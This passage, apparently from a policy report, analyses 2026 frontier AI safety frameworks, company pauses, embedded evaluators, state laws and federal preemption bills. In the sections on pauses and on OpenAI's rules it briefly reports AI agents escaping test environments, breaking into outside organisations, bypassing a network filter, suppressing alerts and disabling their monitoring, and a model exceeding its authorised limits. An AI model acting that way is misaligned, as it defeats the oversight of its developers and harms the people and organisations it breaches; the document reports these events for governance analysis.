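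Many signatories missed the deadline. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with published policies, so at least eight of the 20 signatories had none. The count predates February 2026, because it includes a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced that month. The number may be higher now that SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework. METR also keeps an index, *Published company policies*, but warns that listing a document does not endorse its content. A company can publish a framework with thresholds so high or so vague that no model will ever reach them.

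### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's policy had some effect on its conduct. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with its third level of safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons. But eight days before the release, it had adopted version 2.2 of the policy, which relaxed the required protection of model weights against theft by some of its own employees. Anthropic appears to have avoided missing its own standard partly by improving its safeguards and partly by lowering the standard.

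Anthropic (2026) made a much larger change on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

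Anthropic reasoned that a careful developer achieves little by stopping alone, because less careful companies would keep going and set the pace for everyone. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the pledge with a public roadmap of safety goals, regular Risk Reports and rules for outside reviewers of those reports. It also separates what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from what the company will do by itself. Defenders of the change can add that Anthropic had always been free to revise its policy and had said openly that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments.

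The newsletter Transformer titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The title describes the pledge fairly but overstates the change in conduct, since both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some work later that year. The best argument against Anthropic's reasoning is that the original pledge was written for a race. A company with a comfortable lead can stop without falling behind, so a promise to pause only when it has such a lead constrains it least when it is most tempted to cut corners. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which contain no exception for a company whose rivals are close behind.

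Risk Reports and outside reviews give readers far more evidence than a promise alone, but readers also have to keep up with frequent revisions. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions, five of them between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Anyone who accuses the company of breaking its policy must first work out which version applied at the time.

### Changes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

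OpenAI had made its own promises depend on competitors ten months earlier, in its April 2025 update. It wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

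OpenAI presented the clause as a response to shifts among leading developers. Fortune (2025) reported that its critics included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. The conditions make the clause narrower than it first sounds, but OpenAI alone decides whether it has met them. If two companies each have such a clause, a lapse by one gives the other an excuse to lapse too.

The same update dropped persuasion, one of four areas in the 2023 version, from the risks OpenAI had to test for. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Fortune reported the objection that OpenAI had made testing for disinformation optional. The change was a small loss for people who worry mainly about catastrophe, as was the shortened list of risks in the EU Code.

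Google DeepMind has revised its framework three times. Version 2.0, published in February 2025, described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that Google's own adoption might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. Google argued, much as Anthropic later did, that some protections do society little good unless every developer with a similar model has them. But Anthropic gave up a firmer promise than Google had ever made.

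Google's later revisions mostly added to the framework. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), announcing version 3.0 for the company, wrote that it covered more risks and refined how Google assesses them. Version 3.1, from April 2026, introduced "tracked" levels that call for proportionate safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has one such level for stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to act unnoticed and to recognise its own circumstances, such as being in a test.

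Version 3.1 also raised Google's security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The EU Code, which Google signed, names the same two groups. The law is a plausible explanation for the change, which came less than four months before the Commission could start imposing fines, though Google may have had other reasons.

Critics have complained more about Google's conduct than about the wording of its safety framework. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published details of the safety tests. Google said it was keeping them.

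### The Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case in 2026 of a framework shaping a release. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached "Critical", the highest level on its scale, for cybersecurity. It also paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* and began a limited release two days later.

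Under the Preparedness Framework, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical needs them during development too. OpenAI had promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified what safeguards would be adequate. The framework therefore required the rating and extra protection, but not the particular form of release that OpenAI chose. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

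But OpenAI was revising the framework at the same time. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* on 18 August that the revision came after Astra had neared the Critical threshold. New monitoring would add a computing overhead of about 20 per cent, a substantial burden for a company short of chips. OpenAI was thus deciding what a Critical model required when it already had one it wanted to sell. Rules written years earlier may well have been too vague to use, but they would have been less open to commercial pressure. By early December OpenAI did not appear to have published the finished revision.

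### Pauses after incidents

OpenAI interrupted training twice because of what its models had already done, whereas the framework's thresholds concern what a model is able to do. The company explained in *Path to Astra* that, after the Hugging Face breach, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

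A second pause followed within a month. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and asked an outside chatbot questions, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then suspended all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

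Anthropic said in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. It had recently discovered that its models had broken into three real organisations. Six months earlier, Anthropic had given up its general promise to pause, so its safety framework probably does not explain this decision. The episode supports Anthropic's claim that it would still stop when it saw good reason to, though pausing part of its training for a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than it had originally promised.

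OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. The company had planned to release the model in October, but in internal tests it did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). None of the three tracked areas covers disobedience as such. However, OpenAI's framework does call for safeguards against a model undermining oversight once its other abilities are high enough, and the Midas Project's complaint in February concerned that clause. OpenAI could have based its decision on the clause, but it had also just been through three months of incidents and was facing questions from several state attorneys general. Whatever the balance of reasons, it postponed a commercial release because of a test result, with no known harm from the model itself, which anyone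 who thinks frameworks never constrain companies would have to explain.

### OpenAI's rules since October

By mid-November OpenAI had apparently resumed at least some training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, describes training in systems with no live internet access, where teams of its strongest models repeatedly try to escape. The company now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external uses, including all internal uses that involve tools. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it is released to customers. OpenAI still cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it would hold back when it needed more time.

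OpenAI also argued, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be "safety cases", the detailed arguments that aviation and nuclear operators use to show that a system is safe enough. The older frameworks let development continue until a test reveals a danger, whereas a safety case would require the developer to give evidence of safety first. It would also apply during training, which is when the Hugging Face agents escaped.

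OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and admitted that they could not yet be as rigorous for AI as in other industries that use them. Its own staff would also write and review them. According to OpenAI (2025), a board committee oversees safety decisions and since 2024 has had the authority to delay a release, but the directors depend largely on what the company's staff tell them. OpenAI's own disclosures show the need for outside review. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) notes that in early October the company reported that agents it was using internally could suppress alerts and switch off their monitoring.

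### Two sets of promises to the White House

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. These included internal and external testing of their models before release, protecting unreleased model weights, sharing information about risks and developing ways to mark AI-generated content. More companies joined later. The commitments were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues, but Congress never passed such regulation.

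Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The companies had offered their models for outside testing in 2023, and in 2026 they also agreed to outside scrutiny of their safety controls, which is closer to the independent audits that the pause letter had asked for. Trump's administration obtained this promise, which Biden's had not, even though Trump had revoked Biden's order on AI.

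Neither document is legally enforceable. NDTV Profit reported that Trump described the accord as "morally binding". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies still largely control what outsiders can see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public. Even so, OpenAI cited the accord in November when it let in four groups of assessors. OpenAI wrote only that the assessments "also support" its commitments, though ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* took this as an admission that political pressure had forced the company to act.

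### Evaluators inside the companies

The chief executives made the stronger promise. On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this arrangement. Apollo, which tests models for deception, observes that outside testers have usually received a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the danger arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst failures may happen while a company uses a model internally, and many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. Models are also getting better at telling when they are being tested. An evaluator who sees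 the training records and talks to staff has some chance of noticing these problems.

Anthropic has largely kept its promise. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers of evaluator, with only METR in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can publish without permission, while those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

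On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced a pilot involving Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's terms are narrower than METR's at Anthropic. They are set out in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and in passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
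|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Internal access | Company laptops, offices and roughly the same tools as the company's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to treat the team like colleagues | Staff on an approved list; OpenAI must be told before substantive talks with others |
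| Use of what staff say | No special restriction reported | Only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently |
| Cuts before publication | Narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable |

In both cases the evaluators may tell the public that the company has removed something and how the removal affects their conclusions. Apollo regards this right as essential. It is a clear improvement on the summer's review by METR and Redwood, from which OpenAI excluded the most awkward questions.

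The other three assessors at OpenAI have even narrower tasks. METR is looking for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them. Mowshowitz likened this to contract work.

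Critics think OpenAI has not done what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said staff "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

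Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI safety closely, welcomed the pilot and its choice of assessors but agreed that it falls short of employee-level access. He noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge its chief executive, Altman, made in September. The accord asks for much less than the pledge, so the pilot may well satisfy it, but on the evidence so far OpenAI has kept only part of the pledge.

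Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally, yet the first embedded evaluator it named was Accenture, a consulting firm with which it has run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will also pay for the work. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business at a laboratory should do this job. Accenture may be competent, but its findings will persuade fewer people than METR's.

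### When the law enforces a company's own rules

Before SB 53, American developers could break their safety frameworks without legal consequences. Under the law, large developers risk a fine for doing so and must publish their reasons for any material change to their frameworks. GovAI notes that the voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, so legislators took much of their rules from the companies they were regulating.

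A developer might promise in its framework to stop training any model that could design a new pathogen until it has certain safeguards. California can fine the developer if it finds such a model and keeps training it. But the developer can keep training without a fine if it first replaces the promise with a weaker one and publicly explains that competitors are close behind. No law was involved when Anthropic revised its framework eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, but the revision shows that a company can change its rules shortly before they apply.

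Legal force also gives companies a reason to put their bolder promises in a separate document that carries less legal risk. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Nothing suggests that the law caused this, and the company gave competition as its reason. But Anthropic had already published another framework for SB 53, so it is doubtful that California could have enforced the pledge anyway.

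California's lawsuit against OpenAI may make that strategy less safe. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public", partly by giving assurances that its experimental tests were under strict control and constant oversight. The claim relies on consumer and nuisance law, which can apply to a misleading promise wherever a company makes it. If the court agrees, developers will have to take their voluntary statements more seriously, and their lawyers may advise them to make fewer.

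The EU does more than the American states to limit how companies rewrite their safety frameworks. Its Code of Practice specifies four risks that every signatory must address, and a regulator can question a company's reasons for calling those risks acceptable. The states have no comparable rules, but they can hold a developer to the framework it has published. If Congress overrides their laws without imposing a similar duty, the frameworks will be voluntary again in the United States.

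## The attempt in Washington to override state laws

By December 2026 Congress had passed no law overriding the frontier safety laws of California, New York or Illinois, and no court appears to have struck one down. But Republicans in Congress and the White House had been trying to override state AI laws since 2025. Preemption is the most serious threat to the three laws because they are so alike that one clause in a federal statute could remove most of their main duties.

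### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans made the first attempt in 2025 by adding a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to the budget bill. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) explains that the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing laws that limit or regulate AI models, systems or automated decisions, but exempted laws that facilitate AI. A compromise shortened the moratorium to five years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025.

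The margin is weaker evidence of support for AI safety than it looks, because senators had many other reasons to reject the moratorium. It would also have frozen state rules on deepfakes, chatbots and much else, and it offered no federal protections in return. The vote left states free to pass the three frontier laws, none of which a governor had yet signed. Wiener added the disclosure duties to SB 53 eight days later.

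### The executive order and its task force

Trump then tried to act without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, directed the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the money in a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme.

Pam Bondi, then the attorney general, created the task force on 9 January 2026. Her memo, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, gives three grounds for challenging a state law: that it is illegal, that it unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, or that existing federal regulations override it. The last ground is weak against a frontier safety law, because there are hardly any federal rules on the subject for it to conflict with.

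The order could not cancel a state law by itself. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) contrasts it with airline deregulation, in which Congress barred states from regulating fares and routes. The task force has no such statute, so it has to sue and win. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced a bill to deny federal funds for carrying out the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026), but it did not become law.

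Trump's threat did not deter New York or Illinois. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 the following July. Both are Democrats with little reason to please the White House, whereas a Republican legislature was more exposed to pressure.

### Utah's HB 286

In early 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican member of the Utah House who had worked at Google, proposed HB 286, a bill much like SB 53, with practically the same computing and revenue thresholds. The largest developers would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. Companies whose chatbots had a million monthly users and were likely to attract minors would also have needed a child protection plan. Whistleblowers would have gained the right to sue.

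HB 286 cleared a state House committee without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to it and considered it "an unfixable bill". The bill died in the Senate.

Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) says that the administration "helped stop" the bill, and the evidence supports little more than that. Many bills die in a second chamber for lack of time or interest, but a letter to the majority leader there is a plausible cause. Opponents had asked Wiener to raise a threshold or drop a clause, but the White House called Fiefia's bill unfixable and didn't ask for such changes, so he had nothing to bargain over.

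In June, Fiefia challenged a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in the Republican primary and won with 69.5 per cent of the vote. Many things affect local primaries, so the result does not prove that Republican voters want AI safety laws, but opposing the White House on AI evidently did not ruin him politically. HB 286 is still a defeat to weigh against the three enacted laws. A law in Utah would have shown that Republican states could pass such rules.

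### The March framework and the Colorado lawsuits

On 20 March the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". House Republican leaders promised to work on a national law, in a statement that EIN Presswire reposted as *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework*. The framework itself did not change anyone's legal duties.

The first important lawsuit came in April, when Musk's company xAI sued to block a 2024 Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differences in how AI systems treat people of different races, sexes or other protected groups. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version removed many important testing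 requirements. The timing doesn't prove that the lawsuit caused the change, but a state can evidently give up much of a law without losing in court.

No one appears to have filed a similar suit against SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. The Justice Department argued that Colorado's law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by compelling discrimination, and the frontier laws contain nothing that would support such a claim. xAI also argued that required disclosures amount to compelled speech and that the state regulates conduct beyond its borders, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). Those two arguments would transfer more easily, but a developer that used them against SB 53 or SB 315 would be attacking rules that some of its largest competitors have endorsed.

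In July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened another route by voting 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicted with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). By the end of November, no court had ruled on the theory. SB 53 has survived the executive order, but mostly because the administration has not yet used its strongest legal tools against it.

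### The Great American AI Act

Industry still wanted a statute. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had opposed SB 53, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through taxes on growth from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. The association also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Those figures support a complaint about AI law in general but add little to the case against the frontier laws, since there are only three and a company can use nearly the same documents for each.

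On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Unlike the moratorium, it would impose federal safety duties in exchange for preempting state laws. Large frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and hire licensed outside auditors every six months. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) adds that the draft would write CAISI, the federal testing centre, into law and give it $100 million a year for three years, ten times its budget.

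In return, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that "development" covered everything a developer did before deployment. The ban covered existing and future laws. Trahan's office said that the three frontier laws would be "federalized", but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the text did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The federal duties on transparency and audits would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

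Three Democrats joined Republicans in supporting the draft, but the Democrats who led their party's House commission on AI rejected it within hours. One of them, Ted Lieu, had worked with Obernolte on an earlier bipartisan task force. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes the commission's leaders as saying the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the three-year freeze. They warned that companies would use the freeze in court to challenge state measures far beyond its stated scope.

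### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan then cut the package down and introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill, which has not become law, would impose duties that grow with the size of the company, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
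|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report on each new model, and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Also publish and follow a safety framework, register, and hire a yearly compliance auditor |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over three years | Also hire a licensed verification organisation for ongoing assessment |

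The spending test would cover well-funded newcomers whose low revenue exempts them from the heavier state duties, but not a company with no revenue at all. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, wants either revenue or spending alone to be enough to put a company in the top tier. He also objects that officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power.

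The audit of a large developer would resemble the one in Illinois, except that the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could no longer pass by promising almost nothing. For the very large developers, roughly five companies, a verification organisation would also judge whether their safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Illinois audit lacks such an outside standard. The standard is loose, however, because a company that expects enormous benefits from a model could use them to justify a good deal of risk.

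The bill defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the states do. Theft of model weights and loss of control would count even if nobody had been hurt, and the developer would have 72 hours to report them. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute, reads the clause as covering any model that escapes its test environment, but asks Congress to settle this by defining "loss of control". It also notes that the government could not subpoena documents or otherwise investigate what developers reported.

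The most novel provision would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a new finding. The company could demand a hearing at which the secretary had to justify the order, and then go to court. Fines could reach $10 million per violation per day.

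The FRONTIER Act would also make this the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on those grounds. In June the Commerce Department had used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline. Under the Act, the department would have had to make written findings and defend them, unless it persuaded a court that export control was a separate matter.

The bill's weakest part is the office that would carry it out. A new under secretary would write the rules, license the verifiers and receive the incident reports. The commerce secretary would appoint this official without Senate confirmation, and the bill provides no money, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* also criticizes the office. The bill also drops the whistleblower protections that were in the June draft.

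### What would be left of the state laws

Section 9 of the July bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could keep general laws, rules for companies that only use AI, protections for minors and rules for their own purchases.

The word "new" is ambiguous. If it means obligations that a state adopts after the federal law, SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would all survive. King and the critique of the implementing office both describe the clause as stopping new state laws. If it means obligations beyond the federal ones, the clause would override most of the three laws. Trahan's summary supports the second reading, since it names all three as the clause's targets. The first reading fits the wording better, because the June draft expressly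 stopped states from "continuing in effect" their existing laws and the quoted part of Section 9 does not. A court would probably give the text more weight than a summary.

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with floor preemption, under which more protective state laws would stand. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. The comparison below therefore assumes that the revision keeps the July duties, and it uses the broadest reading of the July clause.

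| State provision | July clause, if it covers existing laws | Floor preemption |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks (all three states) | Displaced | Mostly gives way to a federal rule with minimum requirements |
| Reports on new models (all three) | Displaced | Little practical difference |
| Regular summaries of risk from internal use (all three) | Displaced | Survives if the federal reports are less frequent or less detailed |
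| Incident reports (all three) | Displaced | Mostly gives way, because most state categories require harm |
| Yearly outside audit (Illinois) | Displaced | Mostly gives way to a federal audit that is at least as strict |
| Company registration (New York and Illinois) | Unclear, since ownership details may not count as risk transparency | Survives where it asks for more |
| Power to add reporting duties by rule (New York) | Lost | Kept |
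| Whistleblower protections (California and Illinois) | Survives | Survives |

Compared with the present state laws, the federal floor would change little for the largest developers. The July bill requires at least as much as the states do on incidents and audits, so the state versions would be redundant or too weak to remain in force. Its fines are also higher in most cases. A company that failed to publish a framework for 30 days could owe up to $30 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53 if the lapse counted as one violation. State attorneys general could enforce the federal rules if they opted in.

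A floor would matter more for some smaller companies. Suppose a profitable firm earns $600 million a year and has spent $700 million on AI development over three years, including one training run above the computing threshold. The three states would require it to publish a safety framework, but it would fall below the FRONTIER Act's large tier. If the July clause is read broadly, the firm would not need a framework at all, whereas a floor would keep the state requirement.

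Most of all, a floor would protect laws that states have not yet written. Without permission from Congress, California could restore SB 1047's audit of compliance with a duty of care, or New York's new office could demand fuller incident reports. Under the July clause, both would probably be void. But a floor would require someone to decide what "more protective" means. If courts compared whole laws, SB 53 might fail because it has no audits. If they compared single provisions, a company could end up following the strictest parts of several laws, which is the patchwork the industry wants to avoid.

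Some state actions would be safe from federal override in either case. California's registry of AI auditors puts obligations on auditors, not developers. The state's lawsuit against OpenAI could continue because it relies on general laws.

### The argument among safety advocates

Few people in the AI safety community object to the federal duties. They disagree about whether to pay for them with state powers.

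Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption of state laws a "generational mistake". He argued that the June draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum, and that state lawmakers had been the backstop during twenty years in which Congress did little about technology. His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to drop preemption. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI left room for a deal, saying that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

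Some critics of the June draft thought much better of the July bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who had called the draft "net-negative as written", called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", as King reports. Nathan Calvin of Encode found it "meaningfully better" than the draft. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes outside audits of AI developers, praised the narrower preemption but asked for further changes, in a statement collected by Trahan's office and reposted by Capitol Releases. None of the three endorsed preemption itself in these remarks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to preemption and to the lack of any route for whistleblowers.

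The argument for trading the state laws for a federal one is that they fall far short of what advocates asked for in 2023. They contain one audit requirement, no power to stop a model and a definition of incidents that did not cover the Hugging Face breach. The FRONTIER Act would require outside audits and broad incident reporting, and would give the federal government power to halt a dangerous model, but it would not add new liability or licensing. It would apply to developers doing business anywhere in the country. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor, admitted that the bill was "not perfect" but wanted one that could pass and be signed. His argument is strongest if dangerous models arrive before Congress can pass a better bill.

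Opponents of the trade can reply that the preemption would be more durable than the federal duties. The preemption in the July bill is narrower than in the June draft, but it has no three-year limit. The duties depend on an office that has no budget and whose head the commerce secretary can dismiss at will. *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that nothing in the bill ties preemption to the duties, so if a court struck down the transparency rules as compelled speech, the ban on state rules could remain in force without them. Congress could prevent this by adding one sentence that links the two.

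Events up to November favoured the people who refused the trade. Each time they objected, the next version took less from the states. The proposals went from a ban on nearly all state AI laws to a ban on laws about development, then to a clause limited to three subjects, and finally to a federal floor that states could exceed. King, who supports the trade, credits criticism of the June draft for the improvements in July. But the states' gains exist only in proposals. An advocate who turned down the July bill has given up federal duties that might have begun in 2027 for better ones that may never pass.

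### The new Congress

As of September, the FRONTIER Act had got no further than referral to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). That month Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote on a combined package in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Eleven other bills carved from the June draft had cleared the House Science Committee, but none had reached the floor. Any bill that Congress has not passed when the new members take their seats in January 2027 will lapse.

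The elections of 3 November changed who will write the next version of the proposal to override state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Democrats also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, so more states may be willing to pass their own laws. Industry-backed groups had spent heavily on the campaign.

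Trahan may now go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes when Politico reported on them in November. Besides the floor, the revised bill would widen incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Democrats have not decided who will lead on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a special committee on it, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because it would take over part of their jurisdiction.

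Support for action comes from both parties. On 19 November George Whitesides and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) lists 26 founding members besides the three chairs. They include Obernolte, Trahan and Lieu, who had disagreed about the June draft, and Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, who had opposed SB 1047. Seven of the 26 are Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Three of those seven represent Utah, where the White House had opposed Fiefia's bill nine months earlier.

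The caucus plans to endorse bills, brief members and bring in experts quickly after an AI incident. A caucus is an informal group of like-minded members and cannot subpoena a company or send a bill to the floor. This caucus took no position on preemption in its founding statement, and its members would probably disagree about it.

Trump, who has preferred voluntary measures such as the White House Accord, could also veto a stronger federal law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans there to pass one. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republicans in the House, while the new caucus has eight Republicans.

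## Who or what caused these results

A safety law can pass without safety advocates causing it. Illinois now requires the outside audits that advocates requested in 2023, but its legislators might have acted because new models alarmed them, because voters were angry about AI, or because AI companies did not object.

### Four explanations and how to test them

The simplest explanation is that advocates drafted the measures and pushed them through. Another is that companies accepted light rules that suited them, perhaps to avoid heavier ones. Incidents and stronger models may also have changed officials' minds, regardless of what advocates did. Or the pressure may have come from voters and groups with other concerns, such as unions and child-safety campaigns. Each explanation predicts something different about when a measure appeared, who drafted it and who opposed it.

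| Explanation | Timing | Authors of the text | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
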